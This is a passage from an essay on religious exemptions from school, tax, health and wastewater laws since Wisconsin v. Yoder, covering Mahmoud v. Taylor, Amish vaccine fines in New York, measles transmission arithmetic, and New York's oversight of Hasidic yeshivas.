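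He expected overruling *Yoder* to affect hardly anyone except the Amish, because lower courts had refused to apply it to other people. Most of the others who invoked it were parents teaching their children at home. The Fourth Circuit rejected a Pentecostal family's claim in *Duro v. District Attorney* (1983), stressing the "unique facts and circumstances" of the Amish. West Virginia's highest court rejected a claim by a family of "Biblical Christian" Methodists in 1981. An Ohio court refused to apply *Yoder* in 1978 because the children were not growing up in a farming community whose members all shared one religion.

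### The storybooks

The Supreme Court eventually did the opposite of what Raley recommended, in a case that did not involve the Amish. In the 2022–23 school year, the public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, which have about 160,000 pupils, added five storybooks with gay or transgender characters to elementary school English lessons. In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl learns that her favorite uncle will marry his boyfriend. In *Prince & Knight*, a prince whose parents want to find him a bride falls in love with the knight who helps him fight a dragon. *Born Ready* is about a child named Penelope who tells his mother that he is a boy.

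The school board had concluded that its English books left out gay and transgender people. It told teachers to use the new books like any others and suggested answers to possible questions. For example, if a pupil said it was weird that someone born a girl could be a boy, the teacher might reply that the comment was hurtful.

At first the schools told parents when a class would use the books and excused children whose parents asked. In March 2023 the board ended both practices. It said teachers could no longer handle the number of requests without disrupting classes, and letting some children leave could expose others to stigma. More than 1,000 parents signed a petition to bring the opt-outs back. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued, and two of the families moved their sons to private schools.

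The parents relied heavily on *Yoder*. The trial judge called that case "sui generis," or one of a kind. The Fourth Circuit, which had ruled against the Pentecostal family forty years earlier, also read it narrowly. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It ordered the board, while the lawsuit continued, to notify these parents before using the books or similar ones and to excuse their children.

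### A new test for burdens on parents

Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a government burdens parents' religion when it makes them submit their children to teaching that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs they want to pass on. Burger had used that phrase in *Yoder* to describe a threat to the Amish community and its religious practice, but Alito applied it to what individual parents want their children to believe. The Montgomery County parents belonged to several religions and did not have to show that any community was in danger.

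Whether a lesson burdens parents' religious exercise depends on facts such as what the parents believe, what the school requires and how old the children are. Courts must also consider whether the school presents the material neutrally or in a way that is hostile to religious views and pressures children to conform. Alito thought that all five books celebrated some views about marriage and gender and rejected others, and that young children would tend to accept what their teachers told them.

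*Smith* should have been an obstacle, since the board refused storybook opt-outs to everyone, whether their reasons were religious or not. Alito wrote that when a burden is "of the same character" as the one in *Yoder*, courts apply strict scrutiny even if the policy is neutral and generally applicable. In a footnote he declined to decide whether the parents had a hybrid claim. *Yoder* therefore no longer depends on the hybrid-rights theory that Raley and many others had attacked. Courts must instead judge how closely a burden resembles the one in *Yoder*, which they may not find much easier than applying the old theory.

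The board lost quickly under strict scrutiny. Alito accepted that schools have a compelling interest in orderly classes, but the board let children skip the sex education unit and some classroom parties. He reasoned that if it could manage those absences, it could arrange the storybook lessons so children could miss them too.

He also rejected the suggestion that unhappy parents could use private schools or teach their children at home. Public education is a benefit, and the state may not require parents to accept a burden on their religion to receive it. Many families also cannot afford to give it up. He called it "both insulting and legally unsound" to tell parents to go elsewhere when their taxes help pay for the public schools.

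### Sotomayor's objections

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that a government prohibits the exercise of religion only when it coerces people, directly or indirectly, into violating their beliefs, and that hearing a story does not do this. She read *Yoder* as a case about coercion, because Wisconsin had threatened to punish the Amish fathers unless they violated their religion by sending their teenagers away at the age when they should have been learning to live as Amish adults. Montgomery County, by contrast, had told teachers not to ask any child to change their views, and parents could still teach their religion at home.

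She had a strong precedent in *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), in which Native Americans tried to stop a federal road through land they used for rituals. Justice Brennan, dissenting, quoted the same "very real threat" passage that Alito later used. The majority answered that Brennan had misread *Yoder*, and that the effect on the Amish would not have mattered if the law had not been coercive.

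Alito distinguished *Lyng* as a case about the government's internal affairs, whereas a school has direct authority over children. The difference is real, but a road through sacred land hardly seems an internal matter, and Sotomayor has the better argument about *Lyng*. Alito's argument from *Yoder* itself is stronger, because Burger objected that high school would expose Amish children to worldly attitudes and values. Burger relied on both coercion and exposure, and he never had to say whether exposure alone would be enough.

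Sotomayor also argued that the test has no limit. Parents might object on religious grounds to books that approve of patriotism, women's careers, eating meat or interfaith marriage, and some had already brought similar claims, as in *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987). She asked whether a school would have to warn parents before a teacher displayed a photograph of her wedding to another woman. Schools would have to predict the objections of hundreds of religious groups, and she expected many schools to drop the books instead.

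Alito's factors set some limits, since a neutral lesson for sixteen-year-olds should be much easier to defend than a storybook that teaches five-year-olds what to celebrate. But he called the message of *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* subtle and still counted it as a burden, so it is hard to know what a school could safely read aloud. The parents did not win control over what other people's children learn, although a school that drops a book to avoid trouble removes it for every student.

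The test can also help people who object to religion in schools. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one court has cited *Mahmoud* in finding it coercive for a state to require the Ten Commandments in public school classrooms.

### When the child does not want the parents to know

Within a year, the Court extended *Mahmoud* beyond lessons. California required public school staff to use the names and pronouns that pupils preferred, and barred them from telling parents about a child's gender identity without the child's consent. One couple with religious objections to gender transition did not learn that their child had been living as a boy at school until after the child attempted suicide in eighth grade. A federal judge blocked the policies for parents who objected. The Ninth Circuit suspended the judge's order during the state's appeal, calling *Mahmoud* a narrow decision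 about what schools teach.

In *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the order for the parents, apparently by a 6–3 vote (Education Week, 2026). In an unsigned opinion, the Court called the intrusion on religious parents greater than the one in *Mahmoud* and concluded that California's policies would probably fail strict scrutiny. The state said it was protecting pupils' safety and privacy. The Court replied that the state could do this while granting religious exemptions, by still withholding information from parents who would abuse their children.

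This was an interim ruling, made without oral argument, on who was likely to win. Justice Amy Coney Barrett stressed the word "likely." Kagan thought everyone would read the opinion as a final judgment, and objected that the Court had rushed a hard question.

*Mirabelli* also helped parents whose objections were not religious. The Court found that they would probably win under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which it has long read as protecting parents' authority over their children's upbringing, including a say in decisions about their mental health. Kagan pointed out that the religious claim was therefore unnecessary, because the due process right covers every parent. Burger had refused to protect philosophical objections like Thoreau's, but in this dispute secular parents did as well as religious ones. A secular parent still might not be able to keep a fourteen-year-old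 out of school, since that is a much larger request than a say in decisions about a child's mental health.

In *Yoder*, Burger could put off the question of what to do when parents and children disagree, because no child had said she wanted to go to high school. California's rule, however, mattered most when a child wanted to keep something from her parents. In the California case, the Court called parents the "primary protectors" of children's best interests and sided with them for the time being.

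### Leaving public school and staying in it

Concern for children's education is a much stronger objection to *Yoder* than to *Mahmoud*. The Amish wanted their teenagers out of school altogether, so an Amish girl who stops at eighth grade loses every later year of formal education, though the local school has little to arrange. The parents in *Mahmoud* wanted their children to stay in public school and miss certain lessons. A child who sits out a storybook misses very little, and the burden falls mainly on the other pupils and the school, which has to warn the parents, find someone to supervise the child and keep track of who may hear what.

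*Mahmoud* helps separatist communities less than its broad language suggests. Alito attributed Burger's remark that few other groups could make the showing the Amish had made to how much the Amish were asking for. Parents who object to one lesson need only show that it interferes with their child's religious development. A community that wants to end all conventional schooling at fourteen must still show that schooling beyond that age would interfere with that development substantially and systematically. A state can then answer with the kind of evidence Raley collected about jobs and education.

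Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined Alito's opinion, wrote separately that courts should also consider how long schools have taught a subject. He counted the novelty of the storybooks against the board, as Burger had counted the novelty of compulsory high school against Wisconsin. That requirement was less than sixty years old in 1972 and is now more than a century old, so the same reasoning would help the Amish less today.

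## When an exemption puts costs on outsiders

Jonas Yoder's refusal to send his daughter to high school did almost no harm to his neighbors, and if it harmed anyone, it harmed her. Other Amish refusals could leave outsiders with higher taxes, dirtier water or a case of measles. A state has a better reason to refuse an exemption when it would harm people who don't share the belief behind it. But officials can overstate that harm, and they often count what would happen if many other groups asked for the same exemption, rather than what this one group would do.

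### Social Security

Since 1965, section 1402(g) of the federal tax code has allowed self-employed Amish people to claim an exemption from Social Security tax. An applicant must belong to a recognized religious sect whose established teachings oppose accepting private or public insurance benefits for death, disability, old age or medical care. The applicant must also give up all Social Security benefits. The sect must have existed since 1950, and the government must find that it provides adequately for its dependent members.

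Under these conditions, members don't pay into the system or receive benefits from it, and the community supports its own dependent members. The conditions also make the exemption unattractive to people who only want to pay less tax. In 1976 the U.S. Tax Court denied the exemption to a follower of the Indian spiritual teacher Sai Baba who opposed insurance on religious grounds, because the faith did not provide for its dependent members.

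The exemption did not cover employers. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter in Pennsylvania, hired several other Amish between 1970 and 1977. He did not pay his share of the tax or withhold theirs. The Internal Revenue Service billed him for more than $27,000. He paid $91, the amount due for one quarter, and sued to get it back.

In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lee without a dissent. Chief Justice Burger, who had written *Yoder* ten years earlier, accepted that paying Social Security tax and receiving the benefits both violated Amish beliefs. The government had argued that paying would not threaten the faith, and Burger replied that it was not for judges to interpret scripture. But he held that the country's need for a sound, compulsory system outweighed the burden on Lee's religion. Social Security was then paying about $11 billion a month to 36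 million people, and he thought it could not easily accommodate "myriad exceptions" for different beliefs. He also saw no principled way to distinguish this tax from income tax. If Lee could refuse to pay, he reasoned, a pacifist could withhold the share of income tax that went to war.

Burger added that people who choose to go into business cannot impose the limits of their own faith on the rules that bind everyone else in that business. Canada's Supreme Court later treated driving as a choice in much the same way, when Hutterites refused to be photographed for their licenses. Burger also worried that an exempt employer would impose his religion on his workers, though Lee's workers were Amish too.

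Justice John Paul Stevens agreed only with the result. He pointed out that exempting Lee would probably save the system money, because Amish people who stopped paying would also lose their right to collect. That is plausible, since Social Security is relatively generous to low earners and large families. Stevens thought Lee should have won under the test Burger said he was applying, which weighed the burden of excusing these particular believers. Burger had instead weighed the burden of other people's claims. Stevens also found Burger's attempt to distinguish *Yoder* unconvincing, because Wisconsin's interest in schooling was surely no weaker than the federal interest in collecting these taxes.

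Stevens still voted against Lee, mainly because he did not want officials judging which religions had the better claims. He thought anyone who objects to a neutral law should have to show a unique reason for an exemption, and Scalia later quoted his wording in *Smith*. Stevens also pointed out that tax exemptions are especially risky because everyone would have a financial motive to join a church whose members pay no tax. Adell Sherbert's claim for unemployment benefits did not raise the same concern, since she would have preferred to keep her job.

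Congress eventually gave the Amish most of what Lee had wanted. *26 U.S.C. § 3127* exempts employers and their employees when both belong to qualifying faiths, so no worker loses a pension because of the employer's religion. Burger's fear of endless claims was a better argument against a court-ordered exemption than against a statute, because a legislature can limit who qualifies through conditions such as waiving benefits. The statute still doesn't cover an Amish man who works in an outsider's factory. He pays the tax, and if his conscience keeps him from collecting benefits, the system takes in his money and pays him nothing.

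### Wastewater in Minnesota

Stevens had complained that Burger never weighed the consequences of exempting the Amish in particular. Judges had to weigh them in a dispute over wastewater, because a federal law on religious land use required strict scrutiny.

In 2013 Fillmore County, Minnesota, began requiring modern septic systems for gray water, the used water from baths, laundry and dishes. Families there from the Swartzentruber Amish, one of the most conservative Amish groups, objected to the technology on religious grounds. They offered to drain the water through earthen basins filled with wood chips, a simpler method that some other states allow. The county refused, and at one point it asked a court to order the families out of their homes.

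Household wastewater can reach a neighbor's well, so Fillmore County had an interest in how the Amish disposed of it. But in *Mast v. Fillmore County* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a state ruling for the county and ordered the Minnesota courts to reconsider. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that a general interest in clean water was not enough, and that the government had to prove it needed septic systems on these particular farms. Minnesota let campers, hunters and owners of rustic cabins pour gray water onto the ground. Gorsuch also thought officials could not assume that filtering the water through wood chips would fail in Minnesota when other states relied on that method. In 2023 the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled for the families because the government had not met its burden.

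The Amish offered the county another way to treat the water. Their case would have been much weaker if they had refused to treat it at all. It is harder to find a comparable substitute for a vaccine.

### Three Amish schools and a measles outbreak

New York first let school officials turn away unvaccinated children in 1860. A 1966 law exempted children who could not receive a vaccine for medical reasons and children whose parents had sincere religious objections. The state kept both exemptions for more than fifty years.

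In 2018 and 2019 the United States had its worst measles outbreak in over 25 years, centered on New York. *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines* (Curtis, 2026) reports that it spread among Orthodox Jewish communities, not the Amish, and that nobody died. The uneven fall in vaccination alarmed legislators. At least 285 schools had immunization rates below 85 percent in 2013 and 2014, and 170 of those were below 70 percent. In private and religious schools, the share of pupils with religious exemptions had recently risen from 0.54 to 1.53 percent. The city health department traced 44 measles cases to a single child with a religious exemption. On June 13, 2019, the legislature repealed the religious exemption and kept the medical one.

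State auditors examined three Amish schools in late 2021 and found them admitting children without proof of vaccination. The state fined the schools a total of $118,000. Dygert Road School was fined $52,000 for 26 pupils and Pleasant View School $46,000 for 23, which equals the maximum $2,000 per pupil, as if each child had attended for only one day. Shady Lane School supplied no records, so officials assumed that one pupil had attended illegally for ten days and fined it $20,000.

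The schools and several Amish men sued in June 2023. They said that many Amish object to vaccines because they are committed to an old and separate way of life and associate vaccine development with abortion. Cory Anderson, an Amish researcher at Penn State, told Curtis that "positions vary" but that there is hesitation about unfamiliar and invasive medicine. The parents could have avoided the law by homeschooling their children. They replied that learning in a group is a vital part of an Amish child's spiritual development, and that the fines would close their schools.

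A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, and the federal appeals court for New York agreed in March 2025. The Amish then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and to reconsider *Smith*. On December 8, 2025, the justices vacated the appeals court's judgment and told it to decide the case again in light of *Mahmoud*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*. Such an order means only that a newer decision might change the answer, not that the lower court was wrong.

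On June 30, 2026, the Second Circuit again ruled against the Amish in *Miller v. McDonald*. They had conceded that the law would pass rational basis review because vaccination reduces disease, so to win, they had to persuade the judges to apply strict scrutiny.

The challengers first argued that the law was not neutral, citing hostile remarks by several legislators. The judges replied that a few members do not speak for a whole legislature, and that much of the debate had been respectful.

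The Amish had a better argument about the medical exemption, which they said kept the law from being generally applicable because an unvaccinated child can spread measles whether her reason is medical or religious. The Second Circuit answered that the state's interest is health, which a medical exemption serves by sparing children a vaccine that would hurt them. Doctors must also tie each medical exemption to a specific vaccine and renew it every year, whereas the religious exemption had covered every vaccine for a child's entire time in school.

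That explains why New York wanted to keep the medical exemption, but it doesn't make a medically exempt child any less contagious. A more persuasive argument is that, before the repeal, religious exemptions outnumbered medical ones by five to one and clustered in the same schools. They reached up to 20 percent of pupils in six schools in Rockland County, where the outbreak was worst.

### What happens when nobody is immune

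Clustering matters because of how measles spreads. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one case of measles infects an average of 12 to 18 people when nobody is immune. They call this average R0. If a share *p* of the population is immune, each case infects on average R0 × (1 − *p*) others. An outbreak dies out when that number stays below 1, which happens once *p* exceeds 1 − 1/R0, the threshold for herd immunity. The threshold is about 92 percent if R0 is 12 and about 94 percent if R0 is 18.

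With R0 at 15, in the middle of the range, the formula gives these results:

| Share of pupils who are immune | New cases per case, at first |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.75 |
| 85 percent | 2.25 |
| 70 percent | 4.5 |
| 5 percent | 14.25 |

Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97 percent of the people who receive them, so in a school where 95 percent of pupils are vaccinated, only about 92 percent are immune. New York's legislators cited a federal goal of 95 percent vaccination. That goal allows very few exemptions, and the state has chosen to reserve them for children who would be harmed by a vaccine.

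The formula assumes that people mix evenly, which they don't. A state can be well above the threshold on average and still contain schools far below it. The Amish plaintiffs said that nearly all Amish schoolchildren are unvaccinated. Measles infects about nine in ten unprotected people who come into close contact with a case, so in a one-room school of 26 pupils with no immunity, one child with measles would probably infect more than 20 of the others. Those children could then spread it to their large families.

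### Does a small, remote group endanger anyone else?

The Amish replied that they are a tiny population in isolated places, and that they add much less risk than all the state's medically exempt children combined. This is right as a point about averages. Moore (2026), in *Amish threaten mass exodus from New York over vaccine fight*, puts the state's Amish population at about 25,000, or roughly one New Yorker in 800, so the statewide vaccination rate would barely change even if none of them were vaccinated.

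The danger to outsiders depends on how often the virus spreads beyond an Amish community and how many of the people it reaches are immune. Suppose an Amish carpenter gives measles to a customer in a town where 95 percent of people are immune. On the same assumptions as before, each case leads to 0.75 others on average, so about three more cases follow the customer's before the outbreak ends. If only 85 percent of the town is immune, each case leads to more than two others on average, and the outbreak keeps growing until officials stop it or it runs out of people to infect.

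The best real test is a 2014 measles outbreak in Ohio. Amish men brought the virus home from aid work in the Philippines, so living apart had not kept it out. *A Measles Outbreak in an Underimmunized Amish Community in Ohio* (Gastañaduy et al., 2016) reports 383 cases, about 99 percent of them among the Amish. Only about 14 percent of people in the affected Amish households had been vaccinated. The virus hardly reached anyone else, which supports the Amish argument, but this was partly because most of their neighbors were vaccinated. Health workers also isolated patients and vaccinated more than 10,000 people, and outsiders paid for much of that response.

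The Second Circuit rejected the isolation argument because measles, whooping cough, tetanus and polio had recently appeared in some Amish communities. It concluded that isolation does not protect those communities, and that the Amish therefore pose no lesser risk to New Yorkers. The first conclusion fits the evidence from Ohio. The second is convincing mainly because Amish children are New Yorkers too. Isolation probably does protect outsiders somewhat, and the court dismissed the case without a trial that could have measured how much. Tetanus is a poor example because people catch it from bacteria in the environment and not from one another, so a child who skips that vaccine endangers only herself.

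The state can rely on more than the risk from the Amish alone, because groups that are each small enough to be harmless might cause harm together if a court excused them all. In *Lee*, Burger only predicted that other groups would ask for exemptions. In New York's private and religious schools, religious exemptions had already nearly tripled, and an outbreak had followed.

### A heavier burden of a different kind

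The Amish also invoked *Yoder* directly. After *Mahmoud*, they had to show a burden "of the same character" as the one in *Yoder*. They argued that theirs was greater than the one in *Mahmoud*, because parents can answer an unwelcome lesson at home but can't undo a vaccination.

The Second Circuit replied that this "measures the wrong thing." A heavy fine may hurt more than a night in jail, but it isn't imprisonment. *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* were about schooling that interferes with a child's religious development, whereas the vaccination law doesn't regulate what children learn, require them to affirm any belief or put school officials in their parents' place. The judges distinguished *Mirabelli* because New York was hiding nothing, while the schools in that case had concealed something important about a child from her parents.

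This is a fair reading of Alito's words, but the result is odd. Parents can get strict scrutiny over a storybook they can contradict at home, but not over an injection they consider sinful and can't undo. The Amish also had an argument closer to *Yoder* than the one about severity. If children need an Amish school for their religious upbringing, a law that closes it could interfere with that upbringing as much as attending a worldly school would. The Second Circuit assumed that the law burdened their religion by making vaccination a condition of attending school. It answered only that this was a health rule and not an attempt to shape what children believe.

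Danger to other people is a stronger reason to refuse the exemption, but courts normally weigh it when a state justifies a burden, not when they classify the burden. A court that took the Amish argument more seriously could apply strict scrutiny and ask whether a milder rule would protect people well enough. For example, New York City once kept unvaccinated pupils home only during a chickenpox outbreak. That would work less well for measles, because people become contagious about four days before the rash appears. The 2018–19 measles outbreak also happened while New York still had its religious exemption. In the Amish's favor, 45 states allow some kind of religious or philosophical exemption. New York might well win under strict scrutiny, but it would have to produce the kind of evidence about these particular children that Wisconsin failed to produce in 1972.

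### The girl who went to school online

The Second Circuit relied partly on a West Virginia case in which the danger to others was much smaller. Krystle and Anthony Perry enrolled their daughter in a public school that taught her online at home. After 16 months, officials learned that she was not fully vaccinated and removed her from the school. The Perrys, who object to vaccines as Christians, had trouble teaching her themselves because Anthony is disabled and Krystle's job supports the family. West Virginia has no religious exemption, but it does not require vaccines for children who are homeschooled or attend small alternatives called learning pods and microschools.

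A federal judge ordered the school to take the girl back while the case continued. In April 2026, the federal appeals court for West Virginia reversed that order by two votes to one in *Perry v. Marteney*. Judge Wilkinson wrote that neither *Yoder* nor *Mahmoud* involved a need for some people to protect the health of all. He relied heavily on *Prince v. Massachusetts*, in which the Supreme Court had remarked that religious freedom does not include "liberty to expose the community or the child to communicable disease." He also cited decisions upholding compulsory smallpox vaccination for adults (1905) and vaccination rules for schools (1922).

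None of this explains why a girl who studies online at home is a greater risk to others than a homeschooled neighbor. Wilkinson answered that online pupils may join school activities and must come in for periodic tests, and that a small difference is enough under rational basis review. Judge Paul Niemeyer, dissenting, thought an exemption for her would hardly affect the state's interest in preventing disease. His argument was stronger on this point. A court applying strict scrutiny would probably have noticed that the school could have tested her separately and kept her out of activities.

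Wilkinson worried less about this one girl than about the exceptions that would follow. He wrote that legislatures are good at compromise, and that judges who keep making exceptions for particular facts will eventually destroy the general rule. Burger had reasoned similarly about Social Security. The argument is much stronger when the exceptions add up to a real danger, as they can in crowded classrooms, than when they cover only children who stay at home.

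### Back at the Supreme Court

On December 3, 2026, the Supreme Court refused an emergency request from James Childs, a Maine father whose unvaccinated son could not start eighth grade at his local public school. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that Maine repealed its religious exemption in 2019 and that 71 percent of voters backed the change the following year. Childs accepted that the state may require vaccines, but argued that it could not deny him a religious exemption while granting medical ones. Maine pointed out that he made his request one day after the United States lost its measles elimination status.

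The order was short and unsigned. According to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026), Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have granted the father's request, but not that of the advocacy group suing with him. Alito wrote *Mahmoud*, so his vote suggests that he may be willing to extend protection for religious parents to vaccines. The other justices gave no reasons. Childs can continue his lawsuit, because the Court denied only emergency help and did not decide whether he should win.

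Two petitions give the Court a chance to settle the matter. Alliance Defending Freedom's *West Virginia Family Asks Supreme Court to Hear Vaccine Exemption Case* (2026) announced in September that the Perrys were appealing. Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026) reported that the Amish petition, case number 26-438, was pending in late October and that the Amish want relief only for themselves, not an end to New York's law.

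Moore reports that some New York Amish have threatened to leave the state. Amish families left Pennsylvania in the 1930s over the school-leaving age, and most other states would excuse the New York families' children from vaccination today. If these families left, their unvaccinated classrooms would move to another state.

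## Communities unlike the Amish

In *Yoder*, Chief Justice Burger wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that "probably few other religious groups or sects" could make the showing the Amish had made. The remark helped him present the exemption as narrow, with little effect on enrollment in Wisconsin's high schools. But members of a newer, poorer or less popular sect with the same objection to high school could fairly ask why the Constitution protects the Amish and not them.

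### An advantage for old and admired sects

Burger stressed that the Amish were not a group "claiming to have recently discovered" a better way to raise children. Their three-century history was evidence that they hadn't invented a doctrine to get out of school, and it let Wisconsin see how generations of people who left after eighth grade had turned out.

A sect founded last year can't offer that evidence, however sincere it is. A judge could still question its members about their beliefs and look at what their children have learned, but some statutes prevent even that by setting cutoff dates. Iowa's school exemption and the Social Security exemption both have cutoffs in the 1950s, so a church founded in 1980 will never qualify for either.

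Burger also admired the Amish. He compared them to Jefferson's yeomen and recalled the medieval monks who preserved Western civilization by isolating themselves. Justice Douglas thought this picture was partly a myth. In a footnote, he cited John Hostetler, a scholar who had testified for the Amish but had also written that drinking was common among young people in all the large Amish settlements, and that the Amish suicide rate seemed at least as high as the nation's. Douglas meant that the Amish were much like other people, and wasn't trying to discredit them.

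Whether a group supports itself matters because outsiders may otherwise have to pay for its choices. Beyond that, making things other people want to buy, such as good furniture, does not strengthen a sect's claim to religious freedom.

### The secular commune

A farming commune might own no cars and teach its children through eighth grade before training them on the farm, because its members think modern life makes people selfish and unhappy. If they took these ideas from Thoreau rather than the apostle Paul, they would not qualify for the Amish exemption from compulsory schooling under Chief Justice Burger's opinion in *Yoder*.

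Elsewhere in the opinion, Burger wrote that a way of life that is "odd or even erratic" should not be condemned for being different if it interferes with no one's rights. That principle would cover the commune as well as the Amish.

Douglas pointed out that the Court had recently defined religion much more broadly in cases about the military draft. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Court counted a belief as religious if it held a place in someone's life "parallel to that filled by the God" of conventional believers. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), it excused a man who objected to killing on ethical grounds and whose views were partly political. A commune that organized its whole life around one conviction might pass this test, but a family that merely disliked the local high school would not. Burger could have replied that both cases interpreted a draft statute and not the Constitution,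 which is a good legal answer but doesn't explain why such a commune deserves different treatment from the Amish.

The best explanation for treating religious and secular parents differently may be that Amish parents think they are risking their own salvation and their children's. No secular parent has a comparable fear. But courts also protect religious people who fear nothing so drastic, and a secular pacifist may find killing as unthinkable as a Quaker does. The First Amendment names religion, which binds judges, but it doesn't stop a legislature from exempting secular objectors too.

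If the commune's members are as committed as the Amish and its children learn as much, its moral claim seems as strong as theirs. This doesn't settle whether either group should win an exemption. Someone who thinks eight grades are too few for the commune's children has a reason to doubt *Yoder* too.

### Asking little of the state

In *The Boundaries of Citizenship* (1994, published as Jeff Spinner), the political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev describes the Amish as partial citizens, who ask little of the state and take little part in governing it. According to David Reidy's review of the book, Spinner-Halev thinks the state should encourage groups not to withdraw, but should accommodate those that really have withdrawn if they don't threaten the justice or stability of the democracy and their members have a meaningful chance to leave. These conditions would allow exemptions regardless of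 a group's age or religion.

The idea is attractive because one reason for compulsory schooling is that voters have power over one another. People who stay out of politics do less harm to others if they are poorly prepared for it. The secular commune could qualify for an exemption on the same terms as the Amish.

The main objection is that children inherit the partial citizenship their parents chose. A fourteen-year-old Amish girl hasn't given up her vote, and she will be able to use it at eighteen even if no one has prepared her to.

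Partial citizenship also fits badly with the way minorities now win exemptions. Since *Smith*, a small religion has often had to persuade a legislature, which means lobbying, voting and making allies. The Amish of Hazleton voted as a bloc when their schools were at stake. If taking part in politics weakens a group's claim to be left alone, a group that campaigns for an exemption weakens its own case for one.

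Spinner-Halev's later book, *Surviving Diversity*, avoids some of this difficulty. He would accommodate exclusive religious groups if they give children a basic education and let adults leave, and with some exceptions he would welcome them into public life. Those conditions do more for the children than withdrawal does, although people could disagree considerably about what counts as a "basic" education.

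### Limited self-rule

Lucas Swaine, a political theorist at Dartmouth, would go further and give theocratic communities "quasi sovereignty" inside liberal democracies. A community would govern much of its own life by religious law, while the state kept enforcing certain minimum standards. This would spare both sides separate lawsuits over individual rules, such as those on schooling or septic tanks.

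Swaine tries to justify the arrangement to theocrats in terms they can accept. He argues that in a society of many faiths, a theocrat can't be certain that he has found the right doctrine or that his leaders haven't corrupted it, and that being wrong would be a spiritual disaster. The theocrat therefore has reason to want people to be free to reject lesser doctrines, to embrace the good, and to work out which ideas of the good are true. This argument may not move believers who have no doubts, and they are the people Swaine most needs to persuade.

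Jean Cohen, in *Sovereignty, the Corporate Religious, and Jurisdictional/Political Pluralism*, criticizes the wider family of theories that give religious groups their own jurisdiction. She worries that they end up denying the civil law's authority over a group's internal affairs, including how leaders treat women, children and dissenters. Swaine's minimum standards should protect these people, but only if officials can enter the community and check, and more thorough checks leave the community with less self-rule.

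In the early 1980s, followers of an Indian guru incorporated their own city, Rajneeshpuram, in Oregon, with its own police force. In 1984 some of them contaminated salad bars in the county seat with salmonella, hoping to keep other voters home on election day, and made 751 people ill. According to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 34 members faced criminal charges before the community collapsed in 1985. Rajneeshpuram was an extreme case, and the Amish have never asked for a police force, but it is a good reason to be more careful about giving a sect public power than about excusing it from a rule.

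### What Hasidic boys learn

Hasidic Jews belong to a strictly Orthodox movement whose communities gather around religious leaders called rebbes. Many in New York speak Yiddish at home and send their sons to private religious schools, or yeshivas, where they spend most of the day studying Jewish law and scripture. New York law requires private schools to provide instruction "substantially equivalent" to what public schools offer (Barclay and Schwartzott, 2025, *Substantial Equivalency Law for Nonpublic Schools Amended*).

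Koganzon (2023), in *The Satmar Option*, argues that nobody, including the state, has been sure what "substantially equivalent" means. It can't mean identical, or private schools would have no purpose. She asks whether a school may spend three-quarters of the day on religion or teach in a foreign language, and whether the state should compare its test scores with those of successful public schools or failing ones.

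Some of the schools, however, were far below any plausible standard. In 2015, former students and parents complained to New York City about 39 yeshivas. Eliza Shapiro and Brian Rosenthal of the *New York Times* reported in 2022 that more than 1,000 pupils at one large Hasidic boys' school in Brooklyn took state reading and math tests in 2019, and all of them failed. They also found that many boys' schools taught English and math for only about 90 minutes a day, four days a week, and often stopped when the boys were about twelve. The city finished its investigation in 2023 and concluded that 18 schools were not providing an adequate secular education.

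*Yoder* helps these schools much less than their defenders might hope, because the Amish objected only to schooling after eighth grade. A boy who finishes a yeshiva unable to read English well hasn't acquired what Justice White called "the basic tools of literacy," though he may have had years of demanding training in reading and debating religious texts.

New York's Board of Regents adopted stricter rules in 2022. According to WSHU (2025), schools had seven ways to show that they met the standard, such as certification by the local school district or the use of approved tests. Nearly two-thirds of religious and independent schools had already done so, according to the New York State Education Department's *Statement regarding 2025 budget amendments to the Compulsory Education Law* (2025). So the rules were not impossible for religious schools to meet.

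In May 2025 the legislature loosened the rules as part of the state budget. JTA's *NY state budget weakens yeshiva oversight in blow to secular education advocates* (2025) called the result a dramatic victory for Hasidic leaders, who had fought state oversight for more than a decade. A school can now qualify through a wider choice of tests. The NYCLU, New York's main civil liberties group, complains that a yeshiva can pass this way even if its scores are much worse than most other schools' scores.

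The law also gives schools until the 2032–33 school year to phase in the tests. A boy who started first grade in September 2025 will be in eighth grade that year. NY State of Politics' *N.Y. lawmakers defend nonpublic school rule changes in budget* (2025) quotes the education department's spokesman as saying that this amounted to "nearly a decade of unchecked operation." In *Gov. Hochul Signs NYS Budget*, the Orthodox advocacy group Agudath Israel welcomed the same provisions as a gain for "yeshiva autonomy." The department held that the new options came too late for schools that had received a final failing verdict in February or March 2025.

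By late 2026, the dispute had shifted partly to money. In October, The Jewish Star's *Hochul joins yeshiva-aiding federal program* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was bringing New York into a federal program that gives tax credits for donations to scholarship funds, which can help pay yeshiva tuition. In November, The Yeshiva World's *CHUTZPAH* (2026), a hostile account of proposed state rules, said they would keep many yeshiva graduates from receiving state aid for college.

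The Hasidic schools won in 2025 through politics, without having to prove what the Amish proved in court. Legislatures respond to organized voters, but the pupils can't vote, and the adults who wish they had learned more English are far less organized than the schools.

### When taxpayers support the group

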